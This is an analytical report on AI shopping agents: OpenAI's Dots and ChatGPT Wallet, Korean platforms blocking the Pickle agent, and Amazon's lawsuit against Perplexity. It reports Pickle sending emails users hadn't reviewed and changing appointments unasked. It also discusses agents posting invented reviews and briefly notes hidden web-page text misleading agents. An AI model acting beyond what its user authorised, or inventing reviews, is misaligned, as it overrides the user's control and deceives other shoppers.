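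Some evidence suggests that customers have begun to arrive this way. iNews24 cites figures from Cafe24, a Korean company that provides online shops for brands, showing that visits to such shops from generative AI services rose 72% in a year, though the figures count visits, not sales. An industry source in the same article described competition to get products onto customers' shortlists before customers search for anything. Pulmuone, a food company, has built a catalogue for AI systems, with names, prices and categories in a form they can easily read.

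Gmarket has two further reasons. As an open marketplace, it has to attract sellers as well as buyers, and its representative promised sellers new ways to reach customers. It also needs more information about those customers. When it launched the plugin in September, it expected to make very personal recommendations by combining its goods with ChatGPT's information about each user. That information is more useful to Gmarket than to Coupang, which has far more past purchases on which to base recommendations.

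This is a reasonable bet for a smaller shop, but it carries a risk, because a Dot that brings a customer to Gmarket can also take that customer to a rival. Olive Young, Musinsa and Gmarket all sell sunscreen, for example, and a Dot that searched all three could compare their prices and delivery dates. This would help customers a great deal, but the most expensive shop would presumably lose sales. Most of the examples in the announcement involve one shop at a time, so it is too early to tell how readily Dots will make such comparisons.

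The companies also have ways to avoid depending on OpenAI, in case ChatGPT turns out to be a poor source of customers or OpenAI starts charging too much for them. Olive Young has Tiki, and it hopes AI will eventually help its customers with payment, delivery and customer service too. In September, Gmarket was developing four agents of its own, including one for conversational search and one that suggests products based on a customer's hidden tastes. Musinsa still decides which outside agents may enter. It has welcomed Dots but blocked logins by Pickle, an AI assistant it had not approved.

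OpenAI's stated reason is that people should be able to get help from Dots on the platforms they already use. It also has an unstated commercial interest, because Koreans have more reason to pay for a ChatGPT subscription if Dots can shop at companies they know, and are more likely to keep it if they use Dots for everyday purchases.

### Who pays whom

The coverage of the partnerships in ZDNet Korea, iNews24 and Lee's article gives no financial terms, such as a joining fee or a commission on sales, and doesn't explain whether a partner can pay for a better place in a Dot's recommendations. It gives no data terms either, so customers can't tell from it what a shop learns about their request or what OpenAI learns about the purchase that follows.

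이데일리's *오픈AI, 기업도 챗GPT 입점 시대…상품 올리고 고객 반응 확인한다* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced a service that lets companies register product information in ChatGPT and see how consumers react. This would partly replace what a shop no longer learns when customers browse in a chat. The December coverage does not connect the service to the arrangement with the eight partners.

These terms affect the advice a user gets. Suppose Olive Young paid OpenAI a commission and a small cosmetics shop did not. OpenAI would then earn more when a Dot recommended Olive Young, even if the small shop had the better face mask. The recommendation would not necessarily be biased, since Olive Young has a large range and may well be the best choice. But the user would want to know about the commission, just as they would with a human shop assistant.

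Subscriptions reduce this problem but don't remove it. A Plus subscriber pays OpenAI $20 a month whether the Dot finds a blouse or persuades them to wear one they already have. Meta's Muse, which 서울신문's *24시간 ‘안 쉬는 AI 비서’… 상시형 에이전트 내놓은 오픈AI* (2026) treats as a competitor to Dots, is free for most uses, so Meta has to recover the cost in some other way.

An agent's owner could offer it for free and take a share of each transaction. People who could never justify $20 a month for help with shopping could then use it, and shops would pay only when they made a sale. But the owner would earn nothing when the best advice was to buy nothing, and would usually earn more from an expensive blouse than from a cheap one. Shops might also raise their prices to cover the commission, passing the cost of the agent on to customers.

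## ChatGPT Wallet and the payment step

At the Korean partners, the customer normally has to take over from the Dot at checkout to confirm the order and pay. In the United States, a Dot can also pay, using ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI released on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's real card details and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

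### How a Dot pays

The user first adds a card, by asking the Dot for help or through ChatGPT's settings. *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (박정환, 2026), written for the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, summarises OpenAI's announcement, help page and terms. The user types the card number, expiry date and security code into a separate secure form, which sends them to a payment company. OpenAI receives only a substitute for the card and a few details such as its last four digits. The card's issuer may then ask for a code or for approval in its own app.

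Using a separate form keeps the card number out of the conversation, and therefore out of the Dot's memory.

OpenAI's 45-second demonstration video shows a purchase from start to finish. A user asks a Dot named Rufus for a present for around $100. Rufus suggests a herb gift set at $59.97 before tax, and the user likes it. A Dot then prepares the order on the shop's ordinary website, as a customer would, and stops just before payment.

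Next, the user sees an approval screen with the shop, the item, the total, the card, the delivery details and the terms of any repeat payment. In the demonstration, the total is $66.30, which is $6.33 more than the price Rufus first mentioned, so the screen is worth reading even after a long conversation about the product. Checking the repeat payment terms could also keep someone from subscribing to a monthly box of herbs when they wanted only one box.

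The user presses "Approve" and confirms with a fingerprint or face check. If their device can't do this, a link or QR code lets them approve on a phone signed in to the same account. When the phone does the matching, OpenAI doesn't receive the fingerprint or face image.

The card network now issues a network token, a substitute card number that hides the real one from both the agent and the shop. The token has its own security code and expiry date, so the Dot can enter it on an ordinary payment page. The Dot then places the order and reports back, and the network charges the $66.30 to the card the user chose.

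The approval covers only what was on the screen. If something important changes before payment, the Dot has to ask again. For example, if the herb set sells out and the shop offers a larger one for $75, the Dot can't buy it without a new approval.

### What the token protects

The token protects the card number from theft. When a customer types a real card number into a shop's website, the shop may store it, and a thief who breaks into the shop's systems can try to use it elsewhere. With Wallet, the thief would find only the token. *ChatGPT Wallet* (Woo, 2026) reports that each token is valid for a single transaction, so a stolen one would be worthless. As with a saved password, a web page can't trick the Dot into revealing the real number.

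Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already use substitute numbers in much the same way. The new part is that an agent fills in the number after a person approves each purchase.

However, the token doesn't help to choose the right item, and would work just as well for a herb set the recipient already owns. The fingerprint check is also limited, because it confirms who approved the purchase but not whether they read the screen first. A careful user can catch a wrong address or an unexpected delivery charge on that screen but, as with a full cart, can't tell from it whether the Dot missed a better present.

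Even with a token, money leaves the user's account if they approve a payment to a fraudulent website, although the fraudsters don't get a card number to use again.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product categories or time, instead of using the approval screen for each one, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). This would suit a weekly grocery order, because few people want to scan a fingerprint for every routine purchase. But a limit of $200 a month would only cap the cost of mistakes, and the user wouldn't discover a wrong item until it arrived. The change may be gradual, since in June Visa expected customers to approve most agent purchases themselves at first, as Fortune (2026) reported.

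### Refunds and disputes

Under the Wallet terms, the shop is still the seller when the user buys the gift set through a Dot, and it handles cancellations and refunds under its own returns policy. If the set arrives broken and the shop refuses to help, the user can take the dispute to the card's issuer, usually a bank. The card keeps its usual rewards and its existing protections for what OpenAI calls eligible disputes, such as a defective item.

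This works well when the shop is at fault, but less well when the Dot is. Suppose a user asks for unscented candles, the Dot orders scented ones, and the user approves the order without noticing. The shop has sent what was ordered and the candles are not defective, so the user depends on the shop accepting returns. According to 박정환's summary, the terms give OpenAI no role in refunds or card disputes.

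Wallet keeps a record of each approval, which could help either the user or the shop in a dispute. If the shop charged $80 for the $66.30 gift set, the record would show that the user never agreed to the higher amount. In the candle case, it would probably help the shop, because the user approved the scented ones.

At the end of the demonstration, the Dot warns that the last four digits on the receipt may differ from those on the user's card, because the Dot paid with a substitute number. A user or shop searching for the purchase by the card's digits may not find it, so the order number is safer to keep.

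### What happened to Instant Checkout

Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at payment. The company launched its first, Instant Checkout, for American users on 29 September 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*). A reporter for Fast Company Middle East used it to buy a $4.81 sticker from Etsy without visiting Etsy's website. The reporter pressed a "Buy" button in the chat, chose a card saved in Google Pay and confirmed the address. The confirmation appeared in ChatGPT seconds later.

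ChatGPT sent such orders to the shop's own systems through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. The shop paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase, according to VentureBeat, while customers paid nothing extra.

According to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, a shop already using Stripe could connect its payments with a single line of code. Shops that didn't use Stripe had more to build. Each shop still had to apply, and it was unclear when OpenAI would accept the applications.

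Instant Checkout was OpenAI's main plan for shopping, but the company "quickly pivoted away" from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). By March 2026, OpenAI had introduced a redesigned service for finding and comparing products. Woo reports that Instant Checkout had failed to meet expectations. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), which covers the partnership OpenAI announced with Visa in June, also says Instant Checkout had struggled.

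Instant Checkout failed, but the reasons are less clear. According to Fortune, it worked only with selected shops, which was probably a large part of the problem. Customers couldn't buy in the chat from a shop that hadn't connected, and shops had little reason to connect while few people bought anything this way. But Walmart did take part and was disappointed with its sales there, so a shortage of shops can't be the whole explanation.

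Wallet's design suggests that OpenAI also saw the connection as an obstacle. A Dot pays on the shop's existing website, so the shop doesn't have to adopt a protocol. 박정환 notes that neither the Wallet announcement nor OpenAI's guide for shops mentions the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

OpenAI has dropped the fee too, at least for now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, cites a CNBC report that the company is not taking a share of Wallet purchases. While that lasts, OpenAI earns no commission when a Dot recommends the more expensive of two gift sets.

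### Why a shop may still refuse the payment

A shop doesn't have to build anything for Wallet, but it may have to change some of its defences against bots. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, expects shops to do most of the adjusting. Many have set up their websites to stop automated buying, for example by resellers who use software to buy up concert tickets, and a Dot can look like another unwanted bot.

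OpenAI acknowledges that a firewall may stop the Dot before it gets to the product, and that a fraud system may reject the payment after the user has approved it with a fingerprint. The second failure is more annoying, since the user may reasonably think the present is on its way.

Its guide for shops, the Commerce Partner Playbook, recommends a way to deal with each. Firewalls should recognise Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that the shop can verify where they came from. Fraud systems should read each request's Forwarded header, which carries signals about the user behind the agent. Without those signals, an order from a Dot's cloud computer might look like payment fraud committed from a data centre.

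OpenAI is also working with fraud-prevention companies such as Forter and Riskified, and with payment providers including Adyen and Stripe. This may achieve more than the guide, because a small cosmetics shop is unlikely to study request headers on its own, while one change to a fraud company's software could help at every shop that uses it.

Even so, Instant Checkout had the advantage that shops connected to it had agreed to receive orders from ChatGPT and had a system ready for them. With Wallet, a shop may not find out that its customers are using agents until an agent's payment fails.

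Some companies will refuse agents on purpose, and a signature makes that easier because it reliably identifies the agent. United Airlines said two days before Wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets. Wallet lets a Dot pay, but the Dot can still be an unapproved agent.

### Who can use Wallet

Wallet was first available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over. They needed a credit card issued there and, according to 남 (2026) in *오픈AI, '챗GPT 월렛' 출시…AI가 상품 구매부터 결제까지*, an American billing address. OpenAI does not accept debit or virtual cards, according to its help page.

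Wallet reached the cheaper Plus plan within weeks. On 4 December, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported that American Express and OpenAI had started extending Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States who had Dots and an eligible American Express card. Two days later, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026) described Wallet as open to US Plus and Pro subscribers, without mentioning a particular card. It is therefore not entirely clear whether Plus subscribers with a Visa or Mastercard can use it yet.

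### What this means in Korea

Korean subscribers can have a Dot but can't add a Korean card to Wallet, so they still pay on the shop's own site or app with the card or payment service they normally use there. British users are in the same position.

Gmarket may be an exception, since reports conflict on whether a Dot can continue to payment there. Even if it can, the customer probably won't get Wallet's approval screen or a network token.

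For most purchases, Korean users probably lose little by not having Wallet. Someone with a card saved at Olive Young can pay for a full cart in a few taps, and an American with Wallet also has to stop and approve the order. If a coat drops in price overnight, neither user's Dot can buy it until its owner wakes up. Wallet saves more effort at an unfamiliar shop, where the customer would otherwise have to type in a card number and address. It would give Americans a bigger advantage if OpenAI let them approve purchases in advance.

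OpenAI intends to make Wallet more widely available. 남 reports that the company will first use the early results to make payments more compatible and reliable, but doesn't name any countries. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a Korean launch date or any agreement with Korean card companies or payment services such as Naver Pay and Kakao Pay.

Bringing Wallet to Korea would probably take more than dropping the requirement that cards be American. A Korean credit card on the Visa or Mastercard network could in principle use the same kind of token, but some Korean cards work only within the country. Many Koreans also pay with check cards, which wouldn't qualify under the current American rules because they are debit cards. Korean shops also often send customers to their card company's app to confirm a payment, and a Dot can't do that just by filling in a card number,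 expiry date and security code.

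## Pickle, Naver and Coupang: agents without permission

A Dot can fill a cart or pay only at a shop that allows it. In Korea, the argument over which agents to allow began with a smaller product, Pickle, an AI agent from a start-up of the same name. Pickle enters shops through the customer's own account, without first making agreements with the shops. By 4 December, Naver and Musinsa had blocked Pickle, and Coupang had revised its rules for all outside agents, including Dots.

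### What Pickle does

Pickle is an AI agent that books restaurants and hospital appointments, phones companies' customer-service lines, and places or cancels orders online. Park Chae-geun, a Korean entrepreneur, founded the company behind it in the United States in September 2024 and released a test version in Korea on 14 October 2026, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 '피클', 탈퇴해도 개인정보 1년간 보관⋯개보위 "법 위반 소지 있어"*.

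To use Pickle at a shop, the customer links their account there. Pickle then shops through its own browser, so it doesn't need the shop's agreement. It can connect to services including Coupang, Musinsa, Kurly and Government24, the state's portal for official services, but these organisations haven't necessarily invited it. One of OpenAI's eight partners told iNews24 that it had no partnership or technical link with Pickle and was watching what the agent did on its service.

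In a test, ZDNet Korea asked Pickle to buy a cleansing balm, a make-up remover, from a platform where the brand has an official shop. Pickle found it for 19,000 won (about $14) on Naver and for 22,500 won with free delivery on Musinsa. It then showed a payment screen, where the reporter checked the details and paid. The process took about 20 minutes, and Pickle could report on the delivery afterwards.

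Someone who already knew the product could probably have bought it faster, but they would have had to compare the shops themselves. For the customer, this is much like a Dot using ChatGPT Wallet, because the agent prepares the order and a person approves it. The main difference is that Pickle has no official partnership and relies only on the customer's permission.

ZDNet Korea reports, however, that Pickle sent emails the user hadn't reviewed and changed appointments without being asked. The article gives no estimate of how often this happened.

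### Pickle's growth

Mobile Index estimates that Pickle had about 34,000 monthly users in October and 577,000 in November, according to iNews24. The October figure covers only the 18 days after the launch, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth. Financial News's *"또 털리면 큰일"… 플랫폼업계 'AI비서 접근금지' 잇따라* (2026) cites daily figures, which don't have this problem and rose even faster, from 5,694 users on 26 October to 220,957 on 28 November, about 39 times as many.

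People also seem to have used the app often. Nearly four in ten of November's users opened it on 28 November, although many had installed it only recently and may have been trying it out. New installations almost doubled in the second week of November, to about 129,000, but rose by only 8% in the third.

Pickle still had far fewer users than the shops it entered. Even if all of them also shopped at Coupang, they would have made up less than 2% of the 33.8 million people who used Coupang's app in September. Pickle also does much besides shopping, and the figures don't show how many people used it to buy anything. The platforms were therefore probably responding less to the orders Pickle had placed than to the prospect of many more people shopping this way.

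### How the platforms responded

The first difficulty was with messaging. On 11 November, Pickle started reading and sending messages in KakaoTalk, Kakao's messaging app, but this stopped a day later. Pickle blamed a slow connection, and Kakao told ZDNet Korea that it hadn't blocked anything. At the time, 서울신문 reported that platform companies regarded outside agents' access as a grey area with no agreed rules.

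Later that month, Naver and Korea's three mobile operators decided not to answer customer-service calls from agents. Naver also restricted Pickle from publishing blog posts and posting reviews of products and restaurants.

Herald Business's *"너도나도 다 쓰는데" 국민 메신저 쓰다 '날벼락'* (2026) describes a 29-year-old who told Pickle to publish a post on a Naver blog every two hours. Naver then permanently suspended the account. It told the newspaper that it didn't punish people just for using an agent, but that bulk posting and other abnormal automated use could lead to a permanent ban.

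Musinsa also started with a narrow rule. It runs product trials for some customers and was concerned that agents would take the limited places. It moved applications to its mobile app and added a bot check to its website, because agents such as Pickle work through websites. IANS's *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows in S. Korea* reports that Musinsa went further from 1 December, with a homepage notice announcing limits on "proxy activity through an automated service". The notice didn't name Pickle, but it covered access to Musinsa's services as well as reviews and customer-service enquiries.

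Naver blocked Pickle from logging in to accounts at almost the same time. iNews24 dates the block to 2 December, and IANS to the night before. Until then, Naver had only limited what Pickle could do with an account.

Coupang announced revised terms on 30 November, and they took effect on 4 December. Anyone using an AI agent or other automated tool on Coupang now needs the company's prior written approval or must use a method it permits. Nam reports that the terms also forbid users to get around Coupang's access controls or conceal their identity. Coupang had restricted automated access before, and it described the revision as a clarification.

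The terms apply well before payment. If a customer asks an agent to find a meal on Coupang Eats, the company's food delivery service, and put it in the cart, the agent needs approval even if the customer pays in person. Financial News reports that the policy also covers Coupang's affiliates and people who shop without a membership. Unlike Naver's block, the policy is not aimed at a single agent.

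Other shops set different rules. SSG.com accepts orders from agents but does not let them contact customer service. Gmarket restricts unapproved agents but works with Dots. Several large retail groups, including Lotte and Hyundai Department Store, were still deciding on their rules in early December.

### Dots at Coupang and Naver

Nam's article about the failed attempt to buy water from Coupang through Dots appeared on the day the revised terms took effect. The failure is consistent with Coupang blocking agents, but a temporary fault or a security system that rejects traffic from any cloud computer would look much the same. Repeating the request the next day, or trying the same order at another shop, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

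Even if the agent had gotten in, Coupang probably wouldn't have considered the order legitimate. Coupang isn't among OpenAI's announced partners, and its terms make no exception for well-known agents.

Nam reports that Naver's customers, by contrast, could still shop there through Dots after Naver blocked Pickle. Naver isn't one of OpenAI's eight partners either. It therefore treated two outside agents differently, although neither had announced an agreement with it.

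One possible reason is that Naver trusts OpenAI's security more. IANS reports that a Naver official told Yonhap News Agency the company would decide on access based on an agent's security and reliability. Another possible reason is that Dots concerned Naver less because few Koreans could use it. Before 3 December, most people needed an expensive ChatGPT plan to have a Dot. If Naver still admits Dots after a few months of wider use on the cheaper Plus plan, the security explanation will be more plausible. Until Naver announces a policy, someone who relies on a Dot to buy groceries from Naver each week would be safer with another way to order them.

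### Would approval solve the problem?

The platforms defend their restrictions mainly by citing account security, agents' unclear authority, reviews and limited stock. These concerns are all reasonable, but some apply equally to approved agents. For those, a rule against the harmful behaviour would make more sense than a rule against unapproved agents.

서 found in Pickle's security document that the company keeps records for 365 days of how it used a customer's cards and linked accounts. Not even Pickle can delete them sooner, including when the customer closes their account. 서 doesn't report that Pickle keeps card numbers or passwords in this way. A log that nobody can alter could help a customer prove that the agent had ordered the wrong thing. But an official at Korea's privacy regulator warned that keeping the information after a customer had asked for its deletion could be a problem.

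Park addressed this on 4 December, telling journalists that when users delete their data, it also disappears from Pickle's servers (안, 2026, *박채근 피클 대표, 개인정보 1년 보관에 "서버에서도 삭제된다"*). That contradicts the security document unless Pickle has since changed its system. Park also said the company was updating its terms on data, and avoided a question about where the servers are.

An approved agent can also leak data, and hidden text on a web page can mislead both Dots and Pickle. But before approving an agent, a shop can ask where it keeps records and for how long, and refuse it if the answers are poor. The shop can also offer a plugin that gives the agent only the functions it needs, instead of access to the whole account. Security is therefore a good reason to require approval, if a careful company can get it. Neither Nam nor ZDNet Korea reports what an agent must do to satisfy Coupang, or names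 one that Coupang has approved.

Authority is a concern because a shop can see whose account an agent is using but not what the customer told it to do. Pickle's emails are an example, because the users had linked their accounts but had not asked for the messages. Naver gives a similar reason for refusing agents' phone calls. An official told ZDNet Korea that it was not yet clear whether an agent could legally represent a user, which makes it difficult to confirm personal information with one.

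Approval would not settle the legal question for Dots or any other agent, but it could make the question less pressing. A plugin can let an agent search and fill a cart without letting it change the delivery address. On the phone, however, an agent that knows the customer's name and date of birth could ask for almost anything. SSG.com's policy therefore makes sense, since an order is a narrow request that the shop can check against the account.

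Doubt about whether a customer authorized an agent is a weak reason to stop it from filling a cart that the customer will check. If someone asks an agent for fried chicken from Coupang Eats and then pays for it themselves, the payment is good evidence that they wanted it. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body, recommended a similar approach in November, according to Financial News. Under its recommendation, an agent could compare flights and rooms freely, but the user would check the company and the terms before booking and share only the information needed. The user could also stop the agent or withdraw its access afterwards.

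Approval does not help with reviews, however. An agent run by OpenAI and approved by Musinsa has not worn the clothes either, so a review it invents would mislead shoppers as much as one from Pickle. Banning invented reviews from every agent would be more direct, and Naver's earlier restriction on Pickle's reviews was close to this.

Enforcement is difficult because Pickle posts through a customer's account, so its reviews can look like the customer's own, and some probably are. A person who has used a shampoo for a month might dictate an honest opinion for the agent to post, and a shop can't easily tell that from an invented review. With an approved agent, the shop knows which company to hold responsible and can leave reviews out of the plugin. The difficulty of enforcement may be the best defence of Naver's login block, if Naver found no other way to keep Pickle from posting. Naver hasn't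 said whether that was the case.

Automated buying of limited stock remains a problem even when the agent is approved. Electronic Times's *AI 에이전트로 티켓·체험단 선점?* (2026) reports that Pickle checked for cancelled seats on sold-out KTX high-speed trains, alerted users and booked the seats for them. The state rail operator, Korail, now blocks agents from its booking system. Pickle may be slow, since it took 20 minutes to buy a cleansing balm, but it can check for cancelled seats all night, so people without an agent would be at a disadvantage even if Korail approved its use.

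This justifies special rules for train tickets, product trials and limited-edition shoes. Musinsa's first measure, which moved trial applications to the app, was roughly a rule of this kind. The same reasoning doesn't justify keeping agents away from goods that a shop has plenty of, such as bottled water, because a Dot that orders six bottles leaves enough for everyone else.

### Lost advertising and lost data

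Industry officials also give commercial reasons, which the platforms leave out of their public statements. Search advertising is a major source of revenue for Naver, but customers who leave the search to an agent see only the few products it selects. An agent can also bypass Coupang's targeted advertising and personalised recommendations. Financial News gives the example of a food delivery customer who chooses from an agent's shortlist and is less likely to notice other restaurants or their advertisements.

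Advertisements may be worth little even when an agent opens the page they are on. Merchants pay to catch a person's attention, and a picture of a waterfall may not influence an agent searching for the cheapest unscented shampoo. If a merchant pays for each click, an agent that opens every result could cost it money without making a sale more likely.

The platforms also lose the behavioural data that customers leave when they browse for themselves. One industry official told Nam that Naver and Coupang would "inevitably take a hit" if agents bypassed the systems the two companies have built on this data. Another, quoted in Herald Business, feared that platforms would become something like subcontractors, supplying goods to customers who deal only with the agent.

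An approved agent would cause most of the same losses. It might cause more, because a shop that answers through a plugin sends a list of products and never shows a page. But a platform that can refuse an agent can also bargain over access. It could ask for a fee, information about what customers wanted, or for customers to finish the purchase on its own site, as they do at Musinsa. Written approval is therefore as useful for protecting revenue as for protecting customers.

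The policies' details offer some evidence about which reason matters more. Coupang's spokesperson told ZDNet Korea that the aim was to protect personal information and keep shopping safe. That explains why an agent should need approval to enter a customer's account, but not why the rule extends to collecting product information or to people who aren't members. Searching for bottled water without logging in exposes very little personal information, but much of the advertising appears in search. Coupang also wants to stop automated tools from disrupting other customers' access, which would justify limiting heavy traffic but hardly one person's search.

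Naver still admits Dots, however, which suggests that Pickle's security and behaviour were a real part of its decision to block Pickle. If Naver cared mainly about advertising, it would have at least as much reason to block Dots, since ChatGPT has far more users in Korea. This evidence could weaken quickly if Naver blocks Dots once more people use it.

Nam's source also explains the platforms' choices by their size, since a smaller shop has fewer customers to lose and more to gain. Size fits the list of OpenAI's partners well, but it is less useful for explaining who blocks Pickle, because Musinsa and Gmarket are much smaller than Coupang and also restrict unapproved agents. Smaller shops may want the customers an agent can bring, but they still want to choose which agent to allow.

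### Naver's own agent and Coupang's recommendations

Naver is also about to compete with the agents it is judging. It is developing a separate app that will make bookings and purchases through Naver's own services at a user's request, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 네이버·카카오도 전열 정비⋯AI 비서 주도권 경쟁 격화*. In late November, ZDNet Korea reported that Naver planned to release it by the end of the year, starting with search, shopping and local businesses. Kakao planned a limited trial of its own assistant in December.

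In the same article, a Naver official said the company could explain its policy on outside agents once its own agent was out or close to release. Naver blocked Pickle's login about a week later. It may have wanted to remove a competitor before launching its own agent. But Pickle's daily users had also roughly doubled in the second half of November, so Naver had a reason to act then even without an app to launch.

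Naver plans to follow the same rule it applies to Pickle. Newsway's *네이버·카카오 AI 에이전트 내달 출격* (2026) reports that Naver and Kakao intend to connect their agents to their own services and expand through partnerships, rather than operate other companies' websites without a partnership.

Getting a shop's written approval is much easier for Naver than for a start-up. A shop has good reason to sign an agreement with OpenAI or with the company that runs the country's largest search engine. It has less reason to spend time on an agent that launched in October. Requiring written approval could therefore favour large companies over small ones, even if Coupang applied the same security standards to everyone.

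Naver may also be worried about agents in general. Electronic Times's *AI 에이전트에 흔들리는 플랫폼 생태계* (2026) reports that the head of Naver's applied AI group named "the user's AI" as the competitor to be most wary of. The comment was about health and medical agents, so it isn't direct evidence about shopping. But the same concern could easily apply to shopping too, because an agent that knows the user well could leave Naver's agent with little to do.

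Coupang's position depends less on having its own agent. Nam mentions only the personalised recommendations in its app, which already do part of an agent's job by suggesting products based on past behaviour. These recommendations work only if customers keep searching and browsing in the app, so Coupang could reasonably want to keep outside agents away even if it never built its own.

### The case for choosing one's own agent

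A Pickle representative defended the company to ZDNet Korea, saying it handles some tasks on websites within the account permissions that users have given it. The company also claims to respect each platform's policies and has been discussing official connections with the platforms. It wants to offer an assistant that people unfamiliar with AI can trust with everyday chores.

It is hard to respect a platform's policies while entering first and negotiating afterwards, at least where the terms already forbade automated access. 이데일리 reports that Park conceded part of this on 4 December, when he acknowledged that Pickle had lacked channels for talking to the platforms. He told reporters that the company had heard many of the platforms' difficulties and that its top priority was a safe, stable service.

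Users have a stronger case than the company does. A shop generally doesn't object if a customer asks their daughter to order the groceries, and many people would find an agent more convenient. In a Google Play review, a man who has run a workshop for 39 years said his bookkeeping and scheduling had become much easier since he gave them to his Pickle assistant. One review is weak evidence, and this one isn't about shopping, but someone who struggles with small text or complicated apps could benefit similarly from help with an order.

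An agent that the customer chooses can also recommend a different shop. In ZDNet Korea's test, Pickle listed prices from both Naver and Musinsa. The prices differed by 3,500 won before any delivery charge at Naver, so the comparison was useful even for a cheap product. Naver would have less reason to have its own agent mention Musinsa when Musinsa was cheaper. If each platform allows only its own agent, customers will have to compare shops themselves again.

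The comparison with a daughter has limits, because the agent also works for half a million other people. One daughter watching for a cancelled train seat troubles no one, but 100,000 agents doing so could leave everyone else without a chance of getting one. The customer's permission also covers only the customer's own interests, so an invented review is still unfair to the people who read it. Amazon's dispute with the American AI company Perplexity raises much the same question of whether an agent with a customer's login should count as the customer.

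These objections are better arguments for limiting what agents do than for keeping them out. A reasonable compromise would let any agent search, compare products and fill a cart if it identifies itself and meets a published security standard. The customer would confirm the payment, and shops could still refuse agents' reviews, phone calls and automated purchases of scarce goods. The platforms would lose some advertising, which may be why none of them has proposed this compromise.

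The government has started to mediate. On 4 December, the science ministry held a closed meeting that included OpenAI, Google, Pickle, Naver, Kakao and NOL Universe, and it plans to continue the talks. 안 reports that the ministry wants the companies to look for a solution together before it considers new regulation. According to ZDNet Korea, the ministry hopes to work out how agents can connect to services safely.

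In the meantime, most of the risk falls on customers. Coupang's terms apply to its users, so a customer who sends in an unapproved agent is the one breaking them. Korail can permanently suspend a traveller's membership account after repeated blocks. The traveller could then lose the account they need for later journeys, while Pickle would have one fewer connected account.

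## Amazon, Walmart and British retailers

Amazon objected to an outside shopping agent a year before Coupang revised its terms, and sued the agent's maker. Walmart instead opened its shop to several agents, after a disappointing first attempt to sell inside ChatGPT. OpenAI named its British partners for Dots a day before its Korean ones. All three cases are recent, but they give some idea of where the Korean platforms' choices may lead.

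### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The American AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can ask it for headphones, and it will find them on Amazon and buy them through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Amazon alleged that the Assistant broke the site's terms of service by entering password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

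Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. Both laws mainly target hackers. They let Amazon pursue Perplexity itself, whereas a shop's terms mostly bind the customer who agreed to them.

The case seemed to depend on whether a customer's permission entitles an agent to use a shop that forbids it. Earlier decisions had not settled this, including two discussed in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* that people exceed their authorized access when they take information from off-limits parts of a computer, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *hiQ* that collecting public data from a website is not unauthorized access. A shopping account falls between these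 cases because it is behind a password but its owner is entitled to use it.

On 9 March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon. It found that Amazon would probably win because the company had not authorized Perplexity to access customers' accounts, whether or not the customers had.

The court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit is under way. The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. By 17 March the appeals court had paused the ban, as Weld (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*, so the ban was in effect only briefly, if at all.

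On appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Perplexity's accusation is plausible, since an agent skips much of the advertising, but Amazon's motive doesn't determine whether the access was lawful. Amazon's complaint about identification is probably its best, because a shop can't apply any rule to agents, even a generous one, if it can't tell which visitors are agents.

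Three appeals judges lifted the injunction on 4 August. It was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the anti-hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, as EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On* explains. The court therefore concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, using Comet as a tool much like an ordinary browser.

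The court largely left open whether a customer's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. It did not need to decide this because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed the shop at all, and that the customer had done so while Perplexity sent instructions remotely.

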